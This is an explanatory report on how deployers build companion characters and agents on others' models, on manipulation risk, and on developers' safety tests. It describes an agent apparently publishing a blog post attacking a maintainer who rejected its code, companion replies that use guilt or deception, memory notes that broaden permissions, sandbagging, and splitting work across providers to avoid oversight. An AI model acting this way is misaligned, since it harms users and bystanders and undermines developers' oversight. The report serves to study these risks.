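# Memory, Personas and Autonomy Added to AI Models by Downstream Deployers: Manipulation Risk and Who Answers for It

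## What does it mean to build a persistent AI character on someone else's model?

Many of the AI characters that people confide in run on a language model that the company behind the character did not train. One example is Tolan, which the startup Portola launched in February 2025. It is a companion app, a product that offers an ongoing personal relationship with an AI character. Users talk aloud to an animated figure, which answers in speech and brings up things they mentioned days earlier. At the start of 2026, its words came from GPT-5.1, a model that OpenAI trained and Portola rented. Portola supplied the rest, including character outlines drafted by its in-house science fiction writer and a database of facts about the user and notes on the mood of past conversations. The app had more than 200,000 monthly users by then, according to OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1*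 (2026), a promotional customer story.

Some apps also message users first. Replika, a companion app that dates from 2017, advertises in its App Store listing that the character checks in "when it matters, not just when you open the app". An app that combined this with what Tolan does might have a character called Mia, who messages a user at nine in the evening to ask how an interview went. The user mentioned the interview on Tuesday and has not opened the app since. Nobody at the app's maker wrote the message, and the company that trained the model has never heard of Mia. This example is hypothetical, but companies already sell every part of the arrangement.

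Lawyers and researchers use the following terms in different ways, so this report defines them here. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and releases it, such as OpenAI. The deployer is anyone who builds a product or agent on a model that another organisation trained, such as Portola. The persona is Mia's name, history and manner. Memory is what the app stores and later puts back into the model's input, such as the note about the interview. The message at nine is an example of outreach. The deployment configuration is everything around the model in use, including the written instructions, the schedule and the users.

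### What the model keeps between messages

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. A call is one run of that procedure, in which the deployer's server sends a block of text and the model computes a reply piece by piece. The model keeps nothing from the call, because its parameters don't change. If a user mentions a sister's name in one call, the model doesn't have that name in the next call unless somebody sends it again.

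A deployer sends text to a model on the developer's servers, and receives its replies, through an interface called an API. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the manual for customers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this interface as stateless by default, so the customer sends the full conversation history with each request. A separate field holds standing instructions, and a persona would naturally go there. Customers may also write the model's earlier replies themselves, so a deployer could send the transcript of a friendship that never took place, and the next reply would continue from it.

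Developers have also begun to offer storage. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless" but will keep a conversation on its servers, with no fixed expiry date, and feed it back into the model. Anthropic is testing a thread that expires five minutes after the last request. In both cases the storage is separate from the model and doesn't change its parameters. OpenAI's billing is consistent with this, since it charges for all the earlier text in a chain of replies as new input at every turn.

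A companion app is therefore, to a large extent, software that composes the model's input. At each turn, Tolan's software rebuilds the whole input from a persona card, a summary of recent messages, a few retrieved memories and some guidance on tone. The deployer, Portola, holds the lasting part of the character. If Portola replaced GPT-5.1 with another model, the character might sound a bit different, but its stored memories, including the one about the sister, would remain. Losing the database would erase the character's history with the user, even if the model's parameters hadn't changed.

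A timer can also trigger a call to the model, without the user doing anything. For the message at nine, a scheduled program calls the model with Mia's persona, the note about the interview and an instruction to write a friendly opening line.

### Who the deployers are, and what the developer can still control

Some deployers are API customers. Others are people and companies who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's involvement. Makers of companion apps belong to both groups, and some do both. Replika tells users that it combines its own language models with third-party ones and with scripted dialogue. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, Character.AI, a platform on which users create and talk to characters, used to train its own models and shifted towards open ones in 2025. Karandeep Anand,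 its chief executive at the time, named DeepSeek and Meta's Llama among them, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

A company that writes a persona card and sets up a database for another organisation's model counts as a "downstream developer" in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The term covers anyone who modifies another organisation's model, whether by further training (fine-tuning) or by building software around it (scaffolding). It excludes those who use a model as it comes, whom the word "deployer" includes. A downstream developer can raise the risk unintentionally by making the model better at something that also has harmful uses. Williams and colleagues also point out that the deployer may know too little about the underlying model to find the dangers in its own changes, while the original developer is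 unlikely to foresee every change that deployers will make.

How much the developer can do about this depends on how it releases the model. A developer that hosts its model can watch usage, limit the rate of calls, update safeguards, investigate abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It can also check customers' identities before giving them access. But it sees only part of what the app does. Mia's persona and the note about the interview pass through the developer's servers as text, but the timer and the database that held the note do not. From a single call, it may be hard to tell whether the user downloaded the app yesterday or has talked to Mia every night since spring.

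Some release options fall between full hosting and full release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists API access to fine-tuning, with GPT-5 as its example, separately from plain API access. With fine-tuning access, the customer can adapt the model to its needs while the developer still runs the service.

When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses all those controls over each downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools and pass the result on, and the developer may never know. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and puts downloads of a single OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, at over 3 million a month. The developer is left with indirect methods. It can look for patterns of abuse on a comparable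 model that it hosts, monitor altered versions that others post publicly, or embed a fingerprint in the weights to try to trace models derived from them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these techniques and acknowledges that they do not make up for the lost controls.

Open weights have advantages too. Privacy is an especially strong one for companion apps, because a person who runs the model at home can have intimate conversations without sending them to any company. Outside researchers can also examine an open model in ways that an API does not allow.

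### How many people use companion apps

Surveys in the US and Britain found different shares of adults who had ever tried an AI companion, but similar shares who used one regularly, at a little under one in ten. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 20.2% of its sample had ever used an AI companion. Of those, 44% used one at least weekly, or about 9% of the whole sample.

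*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition is broad. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one purpose from a list that ran from romantic chat to simple amusement. Of this group, 83% had used ChatGPT in that period and 8% had used Character.AI, so Character.AI's users made up only about 2% of adult internet users. Much of the emotional use of AI probably happens on general assistants that developers run themselves. Some users even do a deployer's work there, since 19% of the group had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality.

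*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) lists more than 130 dedicated companion apps and identifies Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as the five mobile apps with the most users. The developer of a popular model should expect people to build characters on it, whether or not the developer intended it for companionship.

### Manipulation, and the claim that a model is incapable of it

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion openly uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation in which the influencer deliberately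 causes a false belief. Coercion, which forcibly narrows the person's options, is a separate category. These definitions have some practical importance because the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the manipulation results Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model are based on their method.

Suppose the user tells Mia that the subscription has become too expensive. A reply that explains what the paid version includes and the free one lacks is rational persuasion. A reply about how empty the evenings will be without the user is manipulation if it works by guilt. A false statement that all the memories will vanish at midnight is deception. If the app locked the user's own photographs until the next payment, that would be coercion, regardless of how the message was worded.

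Real cases are harder to judge. In November 2026, Phillips published in *The Ticker Tape* the answers that several companion characters gave when asked whether they were human. Characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid said yes, while the assistant Pi said it was an AI. One of the Character.AI characters was Oscar Wilde, and a user who opens that chat presumably knows he isn't real. The Nastia character's claim to be "fully flesh and blood" is harder to excuse. But the definition of deception requires it to be deliberate, and this claim may not have been. The deployer may have asked only for a character that stays in role, and the developer for a model that follows instructions. Akbulut and colleagues avoid having to establish intent by measuring what they can observe: how often a model uses manipulative cues, and how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift after talking to it.

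Those two measurements correspond to two kinds of harm. Manipulation harms the process of deciding, because it subverts the person's judgement even when it fails. It may also harm the outcome, if the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest. No developer could plausibly claim that a current model can't write the guilt-laden message about empty evenings, since the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested used manipulative tactics when they prompted it to. A claim of inability therefore has to be about the message's effect, which depends partly on who receives it and how they feel about the sender.

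Such claims are part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument covers only that use, just as proof that a bridge can carry cars doesn't show that it can carry trains.

An inability claim is the claim that a model is incapable of causing a given harm, even if it tried or someone told it to. Developers base it on tests run before release. Because it doesn't depend on refusals, filters or monitoring, it is the only kind of argument that could still hold after a model is downloaded, when anyone can remove those safeguards. But a downloaded model is also the kind that deployers can change most freely.

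It is debatable whether a developer's inability claim applies to a product like Mia. The model's parameters are the same, and a note about a job interview does not obviously make a weak persuader strong. But the tests may have involved strangers in a single short chat, whereas Mia can draw on months of personal disclosures and choose when to write. The answer depends partly on facts about models and people, and partly on what the developer's claim covered.

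The other question is whether the developer, the deployer, or both are responsible for what such a product can do to people. Character.AI shows that this question has practical consequences. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families have sued the company, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. On 12 October 2026, with several lawsuits still running, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a bankrupt firm keep operating under court supervision. It is looking for a buyer and will wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrives, but the open models it built on will still be available to download either way.

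## How do deployers give a model memory, a persona and the ability to make contact first?

A character like Mia needs three layers of ordinary software around the model, one each for persona, memory and outreach. A deployer can add a fourth that favours replies that keep users talking. The first three require no access to the model's parameters, and the software for them can be free. OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, lets anyone run an AI agent (a model that software calls repeatedly and connects to tools) on a home computer. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* summarises OpenClaw as a collection of prompts, a connector to services such as Slack and email, and a timer.

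### The persona

OpenClaw keeps the persona text in a file named SOUL.md and adds that text to the model's input before every conversation. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which a new agent starts from, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone," followed by instructions to have opinions, disagree and find things amusing or boring.

A bare model can play a character for one conversation if a user asks it to. The persona text keeps the character consistent across conversations, so a user who talks to Mia in March will find her similar in June. The deployer decides what the character is like before the conversation starts, and doesn't have to show the user the persona text.

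A persona may not stay as the deployer wrote it. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own persona file while it runs, and the default text encourages this: "This file is yours to evolve." According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a new agent is generic, but after a week it has an email account, a social media presence and opinions about AI identity. After a few months, the agent could be using a persona that no person has written or even read.

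### Writing the memories

Resending the full conversation history with every call gets expensive. According to OpenClaw, a full history is roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), while a call that starts afresh uses 2,000 to 5,000. A long enough history would also exceed the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once.

Deployers therefore condense the transcript. Their software can do this by sending a language model the recent conversation with an instruction to write down what is worth keeping. The result might be a summary of the evening, a list of facts such as the sister's name, or a profile of the user that the model revises over time. OpenClaw keeps all three in plain text files that the owner can read: dated daily notes for running observations, MEMORY.md for lasting facts and decisions, and USER.md for the user's preferences,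 relationships and style of communication. It loads MEMORY.md and USER.md at the start of each session.

Software can also have the model draw conclusions from stored memories. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town of 25 characters on the model behind ChatGPT and gave each character a running log of everything it did or observed. The software asked the model to rate each entry's importance from 1 to 10. Whenever the ratings of recent entries added up to more than 150, the software started a process the researchers called reflection. It sent the model the 100 latest entries and asked which three questions they could answer. Then it looked up the memories relevant to each question, asked the model for five insights, and saved those to the log as new memories. Reflection happened two or three times per simulated day.

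For example, when a character named Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he at first named a neighbour from his college dormitory, only because they crossed paths most often. With reflection, the log also contained the insight that Klaus was passionate about research, and he named Maria, who did research too.

In a companion app, the same process could produce a line such as "has trusted her own judgement less since the breakup". The user never typed that sentence and may not know the app has stored it. It would be as useful for selling her something as for helping a character comfort her.

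The notes can also be wrong. Park and colleagues found that their characters sometimes embellished their memories with invented detail. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that models more systematically write down more than the user said. The researchers had agents built on five Claude models do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". On a five-level scale of how much each permitted, 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the original instruction, by about two levels on average.

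Something similar happened with emotional conversations, which are closer to what companion apps handle. Liang and colleagues wrote messages in which a user described a painful event, such as the death of a pet, and asked for kindness. In about 48% of the resulting notes, this temporary request became an explicit rule for how to judge the user's work in future. Notes like these can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

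### Choosing which memories to use

After a few months the store may hold thousands of entries, and the software has to pick the few that go into the next call. Park and colleagues did this with a scoring rule. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that work by retrieval still use it. Each memory gets a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The full version multiplies each term by a weight, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

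Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every six days. The original used simulated hours. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns once, when the software saves the memory. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as an example of a 10.

Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

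Suppose that 72 hours ago a user told Mia about a breakup, and an hour ago the user mentioned lunch. The software is now preparing the evening message.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup, 72 hours ago | 0.995⁷² ≈ 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lunch, 1 hour ago | 0.995¹ ≈ 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The breakup scores much higher, so if the software passes on only the top memory, the model will write the evening message around the breakup. The recency figures follow from the formula, but the importance and relevance figures are illustrative. The example also adds the three terms directly, whereas Park and colleagues first rescaled each one so that its lowest value among all the memories became 0 and its highest became 1. With only these two memories, the rescaled scores would be 2 for the breakup and 1 for lunch, which gives the same order.

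The passage of time does little to keep the breakup from being retrieved. With these figures, even after the breakup's recency had fallen to zero, it would still outscore an hour-old lunch by 1.7 to 1.3. Recency is also measured from the last retrieval, so each retrieval raises it again. Just after the evening message, the breakup scores 2.7, more than it did before. An app that used this rule unchanged would tend to return to a painful subject partly because it had already brought it up, without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

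The deployer can influence which memories count as relevant. When a user writes, the software can compare the stored memories with the user's message. At nine in the evening, there is no user message, so the deployer has to supply the text for comparison. If that text is "how is the user feeling?", the breakup scores high. If it is "what did the user enjoy today?", relevance might be 0.1 for the breakup and 0.9 for lunch, so lunch would outscore the breakup by 2.0 to 1.7. One line of configuration could therefore determine whether the message is about the breakup or lunch.

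### Putting the input together and making contact

The software then joins the pieces into a single input, much as Tolan's does at every turn. For Mia's evening message, it would add the current time and an instruction to write an opening line. In 2023, Park and colleagues used almost the same method to let their characters start conversations. In one case, the software gave the model a description of a father, John, the time of day, the observation that his son Eddy was out for a walk, and a summary of what John remembered about Eddy, then asked what John would say. The model produced the same kind of message as Mia's question about the interview: "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?"

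OpenClaw calls the model on a timer, using a feature named the heartbeat. By default, it does this every 30 minutes, with a standard prompt to check a to-do file and follow it. If nothing needs attention, the model is supposed to reply with a fixed code, which the software discards. The software treats any other reply as an alert and can pass it on to the owner. The deployer therefore decides how often the model has a chance to make contact, and the model's output determines whether a message goes out. The documentation lists a "human check-in" among the uses, meaning an occasional light message to ask whether the owner needs anything. A simpler app could send a message every evening without leaving that choice to the model.

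The heartbeat prompt goes into the part of the input that normally holds the user's words. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Nous Research's manual page for a similar feature in another agent framework, describes the same arrangement. So when the model seems to write first, it is technically answering a message from a timer, and the software delivers that answer to a person who hasn't asked for one.

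To contact a user first, a model needs a channel for its messages. A phone app can use notifications. OpenClaw can send messages through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or iMessage. On WhatsApp, the character's message would appear in the same list as messages from the user's friends. By default, OpenClaw doesn't deliver heartbeat messages until the owner picks a destination, and the owner can also limit heartbeats to certain hours.

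Outreach lets a deployer choose when its system starts a conversation, and the deployer could learn from its logs when each user is most likely to answer. People who use a bare model choose the time themselves, and may well choose one when they are thinking clearly. An agent with its own email address, blog or GitHub account can also reach people who never agreed to talk to it.

### Selecting replies for engagement

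An optional fourth layer, added to the persona, memory and outreach, gives Mia a purpose beyond what the persona text specifies, which is to get the user to write back or return the next day. The deployer trains a small second model, the scorer, on logs of past conversations to predict whether a given reply will do this. For each new message, the main model drafts several candidate replies, the scorer ranks them, and the user receives the highest-ranked one. The companion app Chai has tried this on live users.

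Selection can have a large effect even though the main model doesn't change. Suppose the model writes a guilt-laden message one time in twenty, and the scorer always ranks such messages first. Without selection, 5% of the messages the user receives are guilt-laden. If the software generates eight independent candidates each time, the chance that at least one is guilt-laden, and so a guilt-laden message is sent, is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A developer that tested only the model and reported 5% would greatly understate the rate in the app.

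A scorer that learns from whether users reply can come to favour messages that provoke guilt without anyone intending it, because it counts a reply out of guilt the same as a reply out of interest. This would happen only if messages that provoke guilt drew more replies, which depends on how people react and can't be determined from the software design.

The scorer applies the same standard to every message for months, so the conversation as a whole tends to encourage more use. On its own, the model might write a warm goodnight in one call and a clingy one in the next, with nothing to connect them. The scorer gives the system a consistent goal even if the model has none that lasts beyond a single reply. Safety tests that look for goals in the model could therefore miss the system's goal.

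Deployers can also fine-tune the main model on the winning replies. The model will then produce that kind of reply without any selection, and its parameters will encode part of the aim. The deployer will no longer be using the model that the developer tested.

### What the developer can see of each layer

A hosting developer sees only the text of the calls, and may lack the staff or the tools to make sense of it.

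| Layer | What it adds to the bare model | What a hosting developer can see | What stays with the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | The same character in every conversation | The full persona text, in each call | How the app presents the character to users |
| Memory | Information about the user from earlier sessions | Memories that the software puts into a call, and the calls that write notes | The rest of the store, and the rule that picks from it |
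| Outreach | Contact at a time the software chooses | A call that looks as if a user had just written | The timer, the channel and whether anyone received the message |
| Engagement selection | A steady push towards more use | Several drafts of the same reply, or the training data if the deployer fine-tunes on the developer's servers | The scorer, and which draft the user received |

Some of the hidden parts can be inferred from the calls to the model. An instruction to write a friendly opening line to someone who has been away for two days reveals that the model is being used to make contact first, and eight calls with identical input suggest that somebody is choosing among the results. A bland prompt to check a to-do file reveals much less.

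Deployers can also divide the work among several models. OpenClaw's documentation suggests using a cheaper model for heartbeats, such as a small version of Llama that runs on the owner's machine. A companion app could write its memories with one company's model and its replies with another's. Each developer would then see only a fragment of the activity, and that fragment would look harmless. Park and colleagues recommended in 2023 that anyone who hosts such agents keep logs, partly to guard against tailored persuasion. If the work is split this way, only the deployer can keep a complete log.

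### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

One deployer deliberately split the work this way. Its agent was a coding agent rather than a companion, but it had the same layers as Mia: a persona, memory files, timers and its own channels.

According to Longterm Wiki, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change on 10 February 2026 to matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The change replaced one function with another in three files and was supposed to make the operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and this task was meant for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change, because he wanted a newcomer to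 learn from it. The maintainers later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

About 30 to 40 minutes after the closure, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words criticizing Shambaugh by name. It then replied to the closure with a link to the post (Willison, 2026). The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

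The attempt failed, but the coding assistant's post had some effect on bystanders. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his own account. His estimate is rough, he was the target of the attack, and some of those commenters may already have disliked matplotlib's policy.

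The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. On the operator's instructions, it had set up scheduled jobs to check for mentions on GitHub, find projects, write code and submit it. The operator rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which also makes it hard to tell which company's model wrote the post.

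The operator also published the agent's persona file. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, with none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The file, written in plain English, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" What it called the only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, with everything else fair game. OpenClaw's own template includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, which the operator's file lacks. But the template's wording has changed over time, so the instruction may not have existed when the operator set up the agent.

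The public record shows that the account proposed the change, that Shambaugh closed it and that the post appeared. Shambaugh plotted the account's public activity on GitHub and found one continuous stretch of 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly running the account. The post appeared eight hours into that stretch.

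We can only infer whether a person told the software to attack. The operator denies starting the post or reading it before publication, and claims to have given the agent very little guidance, mostly in short messages such as "Respond how you want". The operator also says they replied "You should act more professional" when the agent reported the negative reaction. Shambaugh believes the post was unplanned and the agent probably wrote it autonomously. The 59 hours are consistent with that account, but also with a person who typed one angry instruction in the eighth hour and did nothing more. The operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to deny giving such an instruction.

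There are other reasons for caution. 404 Media, which calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent, points out that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, had contained a lot of human activity posing as AI behaviour. The agent's own statements don't resolve the doubt, because in one comment it mentioned guidance from its operator after the incident and also claimed to have deployed itself. The persona file is ambiguous too. The agent had permission to edit it, so either the operator or the model could have written the line about not standing down.

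Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people think. Either someone now has a cheap and untraceable tool for harassment, or, without anyone asking it to, software attacked a person who stood in its way. That seems right for the person under attack, but the difference matters a great deal when assigning blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent.

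But even in the operator's version of events, a person chose to give a combative character its own accounts, timers and the ability to publish without review. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared, and has not clearly explained why.

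## What do developers test before they say a model cannot manipulate people dangerously?

Shambaugh didn't give in to the blog post, but one person's resistance is poor evidence of what a model can do to people in general. A developer that wants to claim its model is too weak to manipulate people dangerously has to try to make it manipulate them. Testers tell the model to change someone's mind, let it talk to volunteers or to a second model, and compare the result with a threshold the developer has chosen.

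### How an inability argument works

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, worked out what a developer would need to argue that a model cannot manipulate people dangerously. They considered a model used inside the company that built it, which might talk an employee into copying its parameters to an outside server. Their reasoning doesn't depend on who the target is, so it can also apply to a companion app, though the setting is very different.

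Developers can argue directly that a model cannot manipulate people dangerously by showing that it fails when testers give it a reason to manipulate someone in a realistic scenario. Unlike many other tests of dangerous capabilities, realistic tests of manipulation need human participants.

A test also shows what a model can do only if the model is trying. Developers normally train their models to refuse requests to manipulate people, so a failure may show only that the model declined. Testers can get around this by using a version without the refusal training, training the model further to manipulate, or finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. This work is called elicitation, and the strength of a direct argument depends on how well it is done.

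As an example of a passing result, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. That is a lot to ask. If every attempt fails, and the attempts are independent, the number of attempts n has to satisfy

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which gives an n of about 4,600. Testers would need that many conversations for each task, without one success.

Developers can also argue indirectly, with evidence that the model lacks some ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three such abilities: strategic planning, theory of mind (working out what other people believe, want and feel) and situational awareness (the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running). This approach costs less because testers can measure each ability with a benchmark, without recruiting volunteers.

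The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the list is complete. A model may also make up for one gap with another strength. One that reads people well but plans badly could still manipulate them in a short conversation. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore recommend direct arguments where possible. For indirect ones, they recommend thresholds low enough to leave a buffer for whatever tools, fine-tuning or scaffolding might add after release. In Mia's case, a database and a timer can keep a plan going for a month even if the model can't.

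Missing abilities can also appear quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Three months later, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). In one of them, the model has to notice that its settings cut its answers short and change them. Google uses these challenges to assess a different risk, but by February it would have been much harder to argue that poor situational awareness kept the model from manipulating people dangerously.

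Both kinds of argument also have to deal with sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. This is a particular problem here because a model that misleads testers about its ability to manipulate is already manipulating them. One check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that is truly weak should get steadily worse as the noise increases, while one that is holding back may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the holding back before it damages the underlying skill. Dassanayake and colleagues do not think any existing check gives complete assurance.

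### The level at which Google would act

Google DeepMind introduced a threshold specifically for manipulation in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, a model meets the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it, in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The result must also be additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

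The condition about scale excludes many cases of manipulation. If an app built on Gemini used guilt to keep 50,000 subscribers paying for a year longer than they wanted to, that would be manipulation and would cost them money, but it might not count as severe harm, which the framework doesn't define numerically. The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which may leave out the unintended effects of an engagement scorer. Google has other policies for lesser risks. Version 3.1 also added a lower level for significant but not severe harm from biological and some other dangers, but manipulation doesn't have one yet.

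Google considers a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the framework's critical levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms. This is an inability argument, although Google doesn't use the term. Google reserves "safety case" for models that have reached a critical level, so it can deploy a model below all of them without one.

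Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level and calls the gap a safety buffer. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. This buffer allows for Google's own progress, whereas the one Dassanayake and colleagues ask for is meant to cover what other people add to a finished model.

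In a separate commitment, Google says its testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding", along with extra computing power, so that the results also cover systems that others will probably build with the model. How well the tests cover those systems depends on what counts as appropriate. For an app like Mia, it would presumably include a persona and a store of memories. In a note on a different risk, Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do.

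Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has new abilities or performs materially better, and only if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff check for this after training runs, using measures such as the model's size and benchmark scores. Only changes Google makes to its own model trigger a new assessment, so a customer can add memory and a timer without triggering one, though Google says it tries to learn from monitoring after release.

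### The study behind Google's tests

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the US, Britain and India).

In the American finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. They then discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had told it which fund to push. Afterwards they divided the money again and decided whether to stake a $1 bonus on their final choice. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition or give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the health experiments, they could trade their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. The funds, campaign groups and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants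 this at the end.

About a third of the participants talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The rest read flip cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a model.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
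|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | Both models beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the model told to manipulate did best | The model given only a goal did worse than the cards |
| View reversed | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The model told to manipulate did best |
| Agreed to a step such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
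| Committed money | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

In most of these comparisons, the instruction to manipulate made no detectable difference to the outcome. It did change what the model wrote. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. For the model given only a goal, the figure was 8.8%. So more than three times as many replies contained manipulative cues, with no measurable gain in persuasion. (The researchers used another language model to count the cues, and had checked its accuracy only on policy conversations, so there are no equivalent figures for finance or health.)

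Participants who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who read attacks on an opposing group, or messages casting doubt on the world around them, were more likely to. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number they tested. Causation may also run the other way, since a model might appeal to fear only after a person has started to resist.

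Mia's message about empty evenings may still be harmful. The guilt in these experiments came from a chatbot the participants had just met, and it concerned topics like farm subsidies. Guilt may work differently when it comes from a character the user thinks of as a friend. But the result does mean that a developer can't judge how effective a model is from how often it uses manipulative language.

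Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were often similar. The effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health, perhaps partly because the health flip cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

The measure of success counts every change of mind, including those that followed from a good argument, so it overstates manipulation. But the experiments may also understate the risk, because ethical limits kept the stakes to a few dollars and an invented supplement. No experiment can directly check whether a model would cause severe harm, so someone at Google has to judge what a shift in a $3 donation implies about much larger decisions.

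Akbulut and colleagues left companionship, romance and mental health for later work, along with highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. Companion apps operate under those conditions. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's public summary of the research, King (2026) adds that laboratory behaviour doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour, and that tests with audio, video and agents are still to come.

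### What Google concluded about its models

Google based its decision to release Gemini 3 Pro on a smaller experiment of the same type. Of its 610 participants, all in Britain, 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read the cards. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people of a given position and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. It beat the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but wasn't significantly better at changing minds. Google DeepMind reported that the results were not near the alert threshold and that the model had not reached the critical level.

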